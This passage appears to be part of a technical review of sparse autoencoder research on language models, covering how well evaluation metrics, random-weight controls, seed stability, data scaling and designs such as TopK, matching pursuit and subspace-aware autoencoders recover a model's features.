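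Probing was more reliable. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a known property from a model's internal numbers, in this case from only a few latents. Its accuracy generally rose with the match between the learned directions and the true ones. But when probes could use 16 latents, nearly every autoencoder scored above 99 per cent on single features that it should have learned, even though the average cosine between learned and true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79. Probes can therefore classify almost perfectly using directions that are quite different from the true ones.

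The measures also often failed to distinguish similar designs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures clearly distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A new design's small gain on one of the other measures may therefore come from the choice of random seed.

SAEBench's scores for written explanations are its closest measure of whether a latent has one meaning. Chanin could not check these scores against known features because artificial states have no text to explain.

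### Detecting known concepts and finding unknown ones

The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a version of a 113-dataset probing test from Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), whose study was critical of sparse autoencoders. As Peng and colleagues describe the design, each dataset posed a yes-or-no task, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The study trained one classifier on Gemma-2-9B's hidden states and another on the latents of an autoencoder for the same model. The latents gave no advantage, even when examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some of the labels were wrong.

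Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts and found four simpler methods that detected them better than an autoencoder did. These included using an ordinary classifier on the hidden states and simply asking a language model. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model write about a chosen concept. At Google DeepMind, Smith and colleagues (2025) found similar problems with autoencoders on a safety-related probing task, and their team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

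A classifier trained on latents can do worse than one trained on the full hidden state even if the latents aren't polysemantic, because the latents are calculated from that state and, as the imperfect reconstruction shows, lose some of its information. But a classifier would need very few examples to find a latent that matched a concept exactly. The classifiers trained on latents had no advantage when examples were scarce, which suggests that such matches are uncommon, at least for the concepts in these tests.

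Peng and colleagues reply that all these tasks start from a concept the researcher has already chosen. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified. In a 2025 study, Movva and colleagues used an autoencoder to find concepts that might predict how many people click on a news headline. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them as more helpful.

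Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a close relative of the sparse autoencoder to study how a model writes rhymes. The model's first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, one latent for words that rhyme with "it" and another for "rabbit", the word that eventually ended the line, were already active. This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and further experiments that changed activations supported the idea. Peng and colleagues point out that a latent for animals in general would have made the plan much harder to see.

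Latents don't need to be as reliable for discovery as for detection. A latent for protests might miss half of the headlines about protests and still help a researcher notice that protests may affect clicks. The researcher can then test the idea by labeling the headlines directly, without the autoencoder. If the same latent were used as a detector, those headlines would simply be missed. Failing to find a latent for a concept also doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since the dictionary may have missed it, merged it with another or split it across several latents.

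## Are the directions found in the model or made by the training?

A latent with a clear meaning may still reveal little about the model, because text has patterns of its own and an autoencoder trained to find sparse patterns will usually find some. Researchers test for this by replacing part of the system with random numbers and checking how much worse the results get. They also repeat the training from a different random start and check whether the same directions appear again.

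### Transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents. Some of the random models were Pythia models that had not been trained. Others were trained models whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up for each token). As a control, they ran a trained model on noise, with a new random vector for every token.

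A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder, then used each explanation to judge whether marked tokens in other text activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored higher. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that explanation scores distinguished trained from random weights in a one-layer transformer.

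A transformer with random weights still carries information about its input. The same token always starts from the same embedding, and each layer only adds to the running sum, so the token's identity stays in the hidden state. A latent that fires only on "cat" is easy to explain correctly, but the explanation describes the text and nothing that the model has learned.

Random layers also preserve sparse structure. Suppose a state is x = Dz + noise, where z is a sparse list of coefficients and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

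Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

which is a sparse combination of new directions with the same coefficients. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found that a random two-layer network could even make its inputs easier to rebuild from a few latents, so random layers may create some of the apparent structure. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

One measure, entropy, did separate the trained models from the random ones. It measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones, where most latents responded to one or a few tokens. Training therefore produces latents that are less tied to particular words, and explanation scores don't capture this. High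 entropy doesn't prove that a latent has an abstract meaning, since the noise control had high entropy too. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Artificial states with known features

Random transformers can't show whether the directions found in a trained model are the right ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial states from features that they had chosen. (This is the team that developed OrtSAE.) Each state had the form

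x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

where the 3,200 directions f were random unit vectors in 100 dimensions. Each b was 1 if the feature was present and 0 if it wasn't, and each c was a strength that varied around 1. On average, 20 features were present. The autoencoders had exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so they started with two numbers that nobody knows for a real model. To measure recovery, the team took each feature's cosine with the nearest latent direction.

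When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any latent.

The task was hard. The Welch bound implies that 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions have a coherence of at least 0.098, so Makhzani and Frey's guarantee covers at most five equal coefficients, a quarter of the number present. But TopK's success shows that the states contained enough information to find the features. BatchTopK's failure is odd because its flexible limit should suit states with varying numbers of features, and these usually had between about 16 and 24. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit leaves training less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test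 this.

In a second version, some features were present in about one state in 16 and others in only three states in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. Such poor recovery can give a respectable score because, with the distribution the team used, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences. The most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent, so missing the rest hardly affects the error. But frequency doesn't explain why TopK had the same score as the other designs when it found about five times as many features.

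The features in these tests occurred independently, unlike those in real text. The team also tried SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial states with correlated features. On these states, TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 both explained about 89 or 90 per cent of the variance. The average cosine between a true feature and its nearest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

### Autoencoders with random parts

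Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders on real hidden states, along with three versions in which some parts stayed random. If the random versions score as well as the ordinary ones, that score can't be evidence that those parts of the ordinary autoencoders learned anything.

- A *frozen decoder* has random directions that never change, while the encoder trains as usual. This shows how much a test depends on the directions. It doesn't make the activations random, because the encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
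- A *frozen encoder* has random encoder vectors, while the activation thresholds and the directions are trained. This shows how well latents score when their responses to text are largely a matter of chance.
- A *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but keeps its cosine with its random starting point at 0.8 or more. The encoder trains as usual. This shows how much of a score is available without large changes of direction.

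The table gives results averaged over three seeds for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, of which an average of 160 are active. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents; guessing would score 0.5. Editing is explained below.

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
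| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen version comes closest to the fully trained autoencoder. Its written explanations scored 0.87, compared with 0.90, and it accounted for 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85. The unexplained part was therefore about two-fifths larger, at 21 per cent instead of 15.

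The limit of 0.8 is also looser than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That is the chance of an exact match, though, and a direction can learn a lot without one. Write r for the starting direction and u for any direction at right angles to it. The rule allows

w = 0.8r + 0.6u

and training can choose u freely. A random r is nearly orthogonal to any particular feature, so w can have a cosine of about 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02. In Chanin's audit, probes were almost perfect with average cosines as low as 0.6. So the soft-frozen directions may have scored well because of what they had learned within the limit, though this is an inference from the geometry. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows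 a cosine of about 0.31. At that setting, the share of variance explained fell to 0.69, while one-latent probing and editing fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

The fully frozen versions are cleaner controls, and they do worse. A frozen decoder with directions spread evenly over the space explained 43 per cent of the variance. The 57 per cent in the table comes from random directions drawn with the same covariance as the hidden states, so they already contain some information about the model. With the frozen encoder, only about 30 per cent of latents had explanations that scored above 0.7, so explanation scores do depend on training the encoder, even though they hardly depend on how far the directions move during training.

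Probing separates the fully trained autoencoder from the frozen versions less well. The team attributes this to luck, since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. But with five latents, the fully trained autoencoder was wrong 15 per cent of the time, while the frozen versions were wrong between 20 and 28 per cent of the time.

The RAVEL editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact and leave others alone. For example, copying some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into the state for "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still have Parisians speaking French. The score is the average of success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, every version, trained or frozen, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The frozen random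 versions matched the trained ones, but the trained ones barely beat doing nothing.

The fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons, and were significantly better at one-latent probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The paper's claim that its baselines "match" trained autoencoders is therefore too strong, and with three seeds, the lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that two methods are equal. Still, the margins are small enough that a good score on these tests can't show that a dictionary is good. The team presents its results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, and recommends training the three random versions alongside any new design.

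On Gemma, TopK's random versions also performed close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's success on artificial states came from the simplified set-up. But if these tests can't show whether an autoencoder has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them.

The team also tracked the directions of a JumpReLU autoencoder during training. After 5 per cent of the training steps, the autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, yet most of its directions had hardly moved. If an autoencoder can reconstruct well this early, two runs with different starting points could both score well while their directions remain quite different.

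### Training again from another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained TopK autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Latents have no common order across runs, so Paulo and Belrose paired those of two runs with the Hungarian algorithm, which matches them one-to-one to maximize total similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the directions, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7.

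Of the roughly 32,000 latents in a dictionary trained on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, 42 per cent were shared between runs. For an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the figure was only 30 per cent. These matches were much closer than random directions would produce by chance, but most of each dictionary was specific to its run. When Pythia dictionaries were trained with nine different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average run's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

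Some of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in another run had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and a vague explanation about characters inside longer words. Shared latents were easier to explain on average, but a latent with a clear meaning in one run can evidently be missing from another.

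Larger dictionaries and larger values of k reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK ones, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

Recurrence across runs is also limited evidence that a direction is in the model, because two runs that share their data and training objective can produce the same error. For example, if training merges two features that often occur together, a second run should produce the same wrong direction.

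### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained a TopK autoencoder 96 times on layer 7 of GPT-2, with 16,384 latents each time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it ignores the encoder. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent.

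Unstable latents fired less often, on 0.18 per cent of tokens compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. The researchers more than compensated for this by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface features of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of explanations for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent and 32 per cent respectively.

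Individual unstable directions rarely reappeared in another run, but the region they occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues identified the main dimensions along which one run's unstable directions were spread. These described another run's unstable directions almost as well as that run's own main dimensions did. The region is fairly large, with an effective number of dimensions about 60 per cent of GPT-2's 768, compared with 80 per cent for the stable directions. Part of this gap is expected, because there were only about a fifth as many unstable directions as stable ones.

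In an artificial example of how this can happen, the researchers created 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 with directions spread through the whole space and 20 confined to one plane, and combined eight at a time to make each state. TopK autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the directions they learned in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time. Any two directions in a plane can produce every vector in it, unless they lie on the same line. The plane is therefore present in the data, but training picks the directions within it because the states give little evidence of which ones were used to make them.

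The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove unstable latents in GPT-2 arise in the same way. Other causes also contribute, such as the tiles that divide up PC1. A region of this kind might also hold features that each need more than one dimension.

The researchers also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Explanation scores could still be high, but few latents were stable across runs. Comparing runs therefore revealed a difference that the explanation scores didn't, and showed that the method doesn't produce stable latents from every input. The researchers also used stability to build a dictionary. They pooled the directions from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the ones most likely to reappear and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and explained nearly as much variance.

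### More data and smaller weights

Longer training makes the directions more stable, but only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable directions fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8 per cent, even with 10 billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives the percentage of latents that matched the reference.

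| Model | Autoencoder | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28.4 | 41.1 | 47.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2.2 | 16.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1.1 | 8.8 | 18.2 |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5 | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7 | 8.4 | 14.9 |

On Gemma, BatchTopK trained on 5 million tokens already came within a percentage point of the reference on loss recovered, though only 2 per cent of its latents matched. Loss recovered makes such gaps look small. Explanation scores sometimes got worse with more data, falling from 0.854 with 5 million tokens to 0.838 with 500 million for one BatchTopK setting on Qwen3-8B. These results fit the JumpReLU run in which reconstruction improved long before the directions had moved far.

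The comparison varies the data but not the random seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same random weights. Runs with different seeds might match even less.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data will agree in the limit of unlimited data if two conditions hold. Training must approach the best possible solution, and all the best solutions must have the same directions, apart from their order. The artificial plane suggests how the second condition could fail. If several sets of directions fit equally well, more data will not determine which set the training finds.

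A penalty on the weights might make the directions more consistent between training runs. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added the sum of squared weights to the loss of TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M. The directions had a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. The share of live latents that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent.

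However, only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents survived with k = 40. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had already found that smaller dictionaries agree more. The number of shared latents also rose, from at most about 330 to roughly 600, so the penalty did more than delete latents that failed to recur. An ordinary autoencoder with 1,699 latents might do equally well, but Jedryszek and Crook did not train one.

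They also report that adding a latent's direction to the hidden state changed the model's text in the intended way 13.0 per cent of the time with the penalty and 6.3 per cent without it. These figures cover only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents sampled without the penalty had one, compared with 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If the other 115 counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0 per cent.

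### Why TopK can be accurate but unstable

TopK recovered artificial features better than any other design that Korznikov and colleagues tested, yet on real models its latents vary more between seeds than those of L1 autoencoders. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the difference on GPT-2:

| Autoencoder | Active count | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
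| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

Some of the contradiction comes from comparing different sets of designs. The tests with 3,200 features did not include an L1 autoencoder. In easier artificial tests, Heap and colleagues found that L1 autoencoders recovered the features almost perfectly when the penalty weight was in the right range. BatchTopK was far worse than TopK at recovering artificial features but equally stable on GPT-2, so whatever caused the gap in recovery has no visible effect on stability.

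No experiment has settled the rest, but the separate results suggest an explanation. The 3,200 artificial features had directions scattered at random and occurred independently, so there was one best dictionary to find, and a correct k helped TopK find it. Real hidden states may contain groups of features that share a few dimensions. If so, several dictionaries would fit about equally well, and nothing in TopK would favor one of them. The experiment with 80 scattered features and 20 in a plane supports this, because the same TopK autoencoders were reliable for the scattered features and unreliable for those in the plane.

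An L1 penalty can break such ties, for the same reason that it should favour one latent along PC1 over a pair of tiles. Suppose two features are present with equal strength. An autoencoder can use one latent for each, or a single latent halfway between them. If k is large enough for both latents, the two codes are equally good under TopK. The L1 penalty favours the single latent with every seed. This makes the result more stable but wrong, because the single latent points along neither feature.

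## What structure do single directions miss?

Every autoencoder described so far leaves part of the hidden state unexplained, and the OpenAI team's formula predicts that some of this error would remain no matter how large the dictionary became. A larger dictionary should eventually learn the missing part if it consists of rare features, but adding directions may not help if it has some other structure.

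### Splitting the error in two

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict the error from the hidden state itself. They used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each autoencoder, they fitted a matrix B on 150,000 hidden states so that Bx came as close as possible to the error e = x − x̂, then tested it on another 97,000 states. This divides the error into two parts:

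e = Bx + (e − Bx)

Bx is the linear part and e − Bx is the nonlinear part.

The error from a missing feature should end up in the linear part. Suppose x = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are orthogonal, and the dictionary contains only u₁. The error is z₂u₂, the projection of x onto u₂, which a matrix can compute exactly from x. Now suppose the dictionary contains both directions, but the encoder switches the second latent off whenever z₂ is below a threshold. The error is then z₂u₂ below the threshold and zero above it, and no matrix can reproduce that jump. Errors that the autoencoder itself introduces should therefore end up mostly in the nonlinear part.

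Real features overlap, so the division is only approximate. Engels and colleagues checked it on artificial states built from an autoencoder's own directions. The estimated nonlinear part correlated strongly with noise they added to the reconstruction (0.90) but only weakly with noise in the states (0.14). A similar check with random directions did not work, so the division relies on real states resembling sums of learned directions.

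The matrix B predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the error's variance, depending on the autoencoder. Shrinkage doesn't explain this. The Gemma reconstructions were about 10 per cent too short, but if B had only corrected their length, the cosine between its predictions and x would have been close to 1 rather than about 0.5.

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active latents had a smaller linear part of the error, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant. As an invented example, a small dictionary might leave 30 per cent of the variance unexplained, with 15 points linear and 15 nonlinear, while a larger one might leave 24 per cent, with 9 points linear and 15 nonlinear. In other layers the nonlinear part fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, though few autoencoders were available for that comparison. Allowing more active latents also reduced the nonlinear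 part.

The nonlinear part seems to contain fewer unlearned features. Engels and colleagues split the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary into its linear and nonlinear parts, which were about equal in size, and trained a new autoencoder on each. These autoencoders left 59 per cent of the nonlinear part and 54 per cent of the linear part unexplained, and the latents from the nonlinear part scored about five points lower for interpretability. Both differences are modest. Each part also contributed to the rise in the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

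A better encoder recovers little of the nonlinear part. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search that used the same number of active latents on each token. The fraction of variance unexplained fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so the one-pass encoder is probably not its main cause. A limit of about 60 active latents could be part of the reason, since even a good search has to drop weak features once it reaches the limit.

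### Features that need a plane

Some features may need more than one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into independent features or into features that rarely occur together. Latitude and longitude are two separate features if they vary independently. Breeds of dog may take up several dimensions, but each breed can have its own direction because a token usually concerns one breed at a time. Points around a circle form an irreducible feature because the horizontal coordinate almost determines the vertical one.

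A sparse dictionary tends to split a circle into separate directions. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Latent activations can't be negative, so a dictionary could cover the plane with four directions, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), but at least six of the days would then need two active latents. If the dictionary instead had seven directions, one for each day, every day would need only one active latent. Training limits the number of active latents much more tightly than the size of the dictionary, so it favours the seven directions.

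These seven latents rebuild each day of the week exactly, and each latent has one clear meaning. But their activations don't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Only the angles between the directions show that. Their cosines are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

Engels and colleagues used those angles to find circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B:

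1. Group the dictionary's directions by cosine, so that chains of similar directions end up together. Monday and Thursday can share a group because Tuesday and Wednesday connect them.
2. Rebuild each hidden state from the latents of one group only.
3. Look at the resulting points along their principal components and score how irreducible they are.

In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century were each arranged in order around a circle. Among 1,000 groups of autoencoder directions, these three ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first measured the strength of the whole feature, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

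Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts and 125 of the 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has circles but got only 8 and 10 right, so finding a circle in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

The researchers then changed the day represented in Mistral's and Llama's hidden states. They trained a linear map from the first five principal components of the day token's state to positions on a circle. In a prompt about Monday, for example, they could set the position to Thursday and replace the rest of the state with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole state from a Thursday prompt. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models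 copied the information to the final token. The circle can therefore carry the information needed for the answer, although averaging the rest of the state removed any other copy the model might normally use.

Two further results suggest that Mistral uses the circle as more than a set of seven labels. When the researchers moved the point to other positions inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" also fell between Monday and Tuesday.

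In Mistral's layer 8, the plane found by grouping directions worked nearly as well as the map trained on the prompts. The average gap between the old and new answers' scores was −2.01 with the plane and −2.58 with the map (lower means a stronger effect). When the same plane and map were applied to layer 6, the plane still gave −2.32, but the map gave almost zero. The dictionary had split the circle into pieces, but grouping the pieces recovered a plane that worked across several layers.

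### Signals that are nearly always present

A signal that applies to almost every token is a poor fit for a sparse code, even if it needs only one dimension. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* studied latents active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope 2 uses a penalty to remove such latents, which makes sense if they are training artifacts.

The researchers tested that idea by removing the subspace spanned by one dictionary's dense latents from the hidden states of layer 25. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still appeared. The results were the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents. The density therefore comes from particular dimensions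 of the hidden state. But this doesn't show that each dense latent matches a feature, since many sets of directions span the same subspace.

Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens belong to the opposed pairs described in the section on orthogonality. The two latents in a pair rebuild a single line, one covering its positive values and the other its negative values, so one or the other may be active on nearly every token.

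The researchers identified six kinds of dense latent:

| Kind | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text |
| Context-binding | Which of a text's main topics is currently active |
| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next-token scores |
| Alphabet | The first letter of likely next tokens |
| Meaningful word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" |
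| Principal component | The direction of greatest variance |

Some nullspace latents help control how confident the model is. The model rescales the hidden state before making a prediction, so a large value in a direction that hardly affects the token scores shrinks everything else. This brings the scores closer together and spreads the prediction over more tokens. Removing one pair of these latents from the state substantially changed the prediction's entropy, but the effect was smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

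Context-binding latents are a problem for the idea that each direction has one meaning. One pair of these latents separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The researchers pushed the model towards one side of such a pair and asked another language model which side the resulting text matched. For the pairs that worked best, 2 to 5 per cent of the judgements were unclear with examples from the same text, compared with 53 to 80 per cent with examples from other texts. These directions may act as storage slots for whatever topic is current, although they could also represent a general property that nobody has identified.

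The six kinds cover fewer than half of the dense latents. The researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

### Choosing directions from what is left

In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues kept single directions but changed how the encoder picks them. Their encoder, mentioned earlier, runs matching pursuit, so it picks each new direction to fit what the earlier ones left over.

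This should help with hierarchies, such as animals and species, if directions at the same level overlap while directions at different levels are orthogonal. Take two general features and one specific feature:

p = (1, 0, 0), q = (0.8, 0.6, 0), c = (0, 0, 1)

The state 2p + c has dot products of 2 with p, 1.6 with q and 1 with c. A TopK encoder with tied weights and k = 2 picks p and q, and misses the specific feature, c. Matching pursuit picks p first and subtracts 2p, which leaves c. Since c has a dot product of 0 with q and 1 with itself, the second step picks c and the reconstruction is exact.

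One test used 20 artificial features, 11 general and nine specific. Three of the general features had three specific versions each. Ordinary ReLU and BatchTopK autoencoders merged specific features with their general ones. A Matryoshka autoencoder kept the levels apart but falsely gave the specific features negative overlaps with one another. Matching pursuit recovered the relations both between and within levels when the overlap within a level was low or moderate, but did worse when it was high.

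On four vision models, it also explained more variance than the other autoencoders at the same number of active latents. The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but those it chose for any one input overlapped less. A user can add steps after training without increasing the error, whereas a TopK autoencoder may get worse if k changes.

On models that handle both images and captions, standard autoencoders often learned separate latents for each, while those using matching pursuit learned many that responded to both. The main tests on real models did not include text-only language models, so this advantage may not carry over to them.

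The paper suggests that matching pursuit may recover part of the nonlinear error. Gradient pursuit, a similar search, barely reduced that error in Gemma, but that test used dictionaries trained with a one-pass encoder. Training the dictionary and the search together might reduce the error more, though the higher share of variance explained in vision models is only indirect evidence for this.

### Switching on whole subspaces

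Weekdays form a simple manifold, meaning a smooth shape such as a curve or surface. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and Rager (2026) distinguish two ways a dictionary can capture a manifold. A small group of directions can span the whole space that contains the shape, like the four axes in the weekday example, or many directions can each cover a small region of the shape, like the seven separate days. In their experiments, autoencoders mixed the two solutions and did neither well, a result they call dilution. One concept was spread over several partly redundant latents, which would explain why the shape is rarely visible when researchers inspect latents one at a time. Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching trained dictionaries for groups of related directions.

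*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) builds the groups into the autoencoder. For each group, the encoder calculates several numbers, which can be negative, and measures the group's strength as the square root of the sum of their squares. It keeps the strongest groups and sets the rest to zero. Each remaining group rebuilds its part of the state using all its directions. A penalty discourages groups from using more dimensions than they need. One group with two directions could therefore rebuild any point in the weekday plane, including late Monday.

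They also prove that an L1 penalty pushes ordinary autoencoders to split the plane among many latents. As with absorption, one latent aligned with a state incurs a smaller penalty than two latents on either side of it. This holds for every state between the existing directions, so adding directions keeps lowering the loss until they cover the plane densely. The proof doesn't apply to TopK autoencoders, though a small k also favors one latent over two.

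Dalili and Mahdavi trained six designs on the same GPT-2 data. Higher scores are better for explanations and variance explained, and lower scores are better for absorption.

| Autoencoder | Score of explanations | Absorption | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.710 | 0.267 | 100.0% |
| JumpReLU | 0.698 | 0.553 | 100.0% |
| Gated | 0.669 | 0.240 | 100.0% |
| TopK | 0.831 | 0.114 | 99.3% |
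| BatchTopK | 0.840 | 0.192 | 99.3% |
| Subspace-aware | 0.833 | 0.046 | 98.9% |

The subspace-aware autoencoder improves most clearly on absorption. Its explanations are no better than those for TopK or BatchTopK, and its reconstruction is slightly worse. This gap may matter more than it seems. If the first principal component held 97 per cent of the variance, as Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2, and both autoencoders rebuilt it perfectly, TopK would leave 23 per cent of the remaining variance unexplained and the subspace-aware autoencoder 37 per cent.

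The new design may need less data. On Mistral 7B, it explained 98.6 per cent of the variance after training on 500 million tokens, compared with 96.7 per cent for an existing autoencoder trained on a billion. Collecting hidden states from this model took about 197 seconds per million tokens, while training an autoencoder on them took about 8, so halving the data would save nearly half the total time. But other researchers trained the existing autoencoder with their own settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the groups.

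In GPT-2, one group of six directions responded to days, months, years and seasons. Engels and colleagues' clusters for days, months and years had used 35 directions in total. The single group is more compact but less specific, because its activation alone doesn't show whether the text mentions a Tuesday or the 1960s. That information is in the group's six unlabeled numbers, so Dalili and Mahdavi had to inspect the space by hand to see how it separated the different kinds of time.

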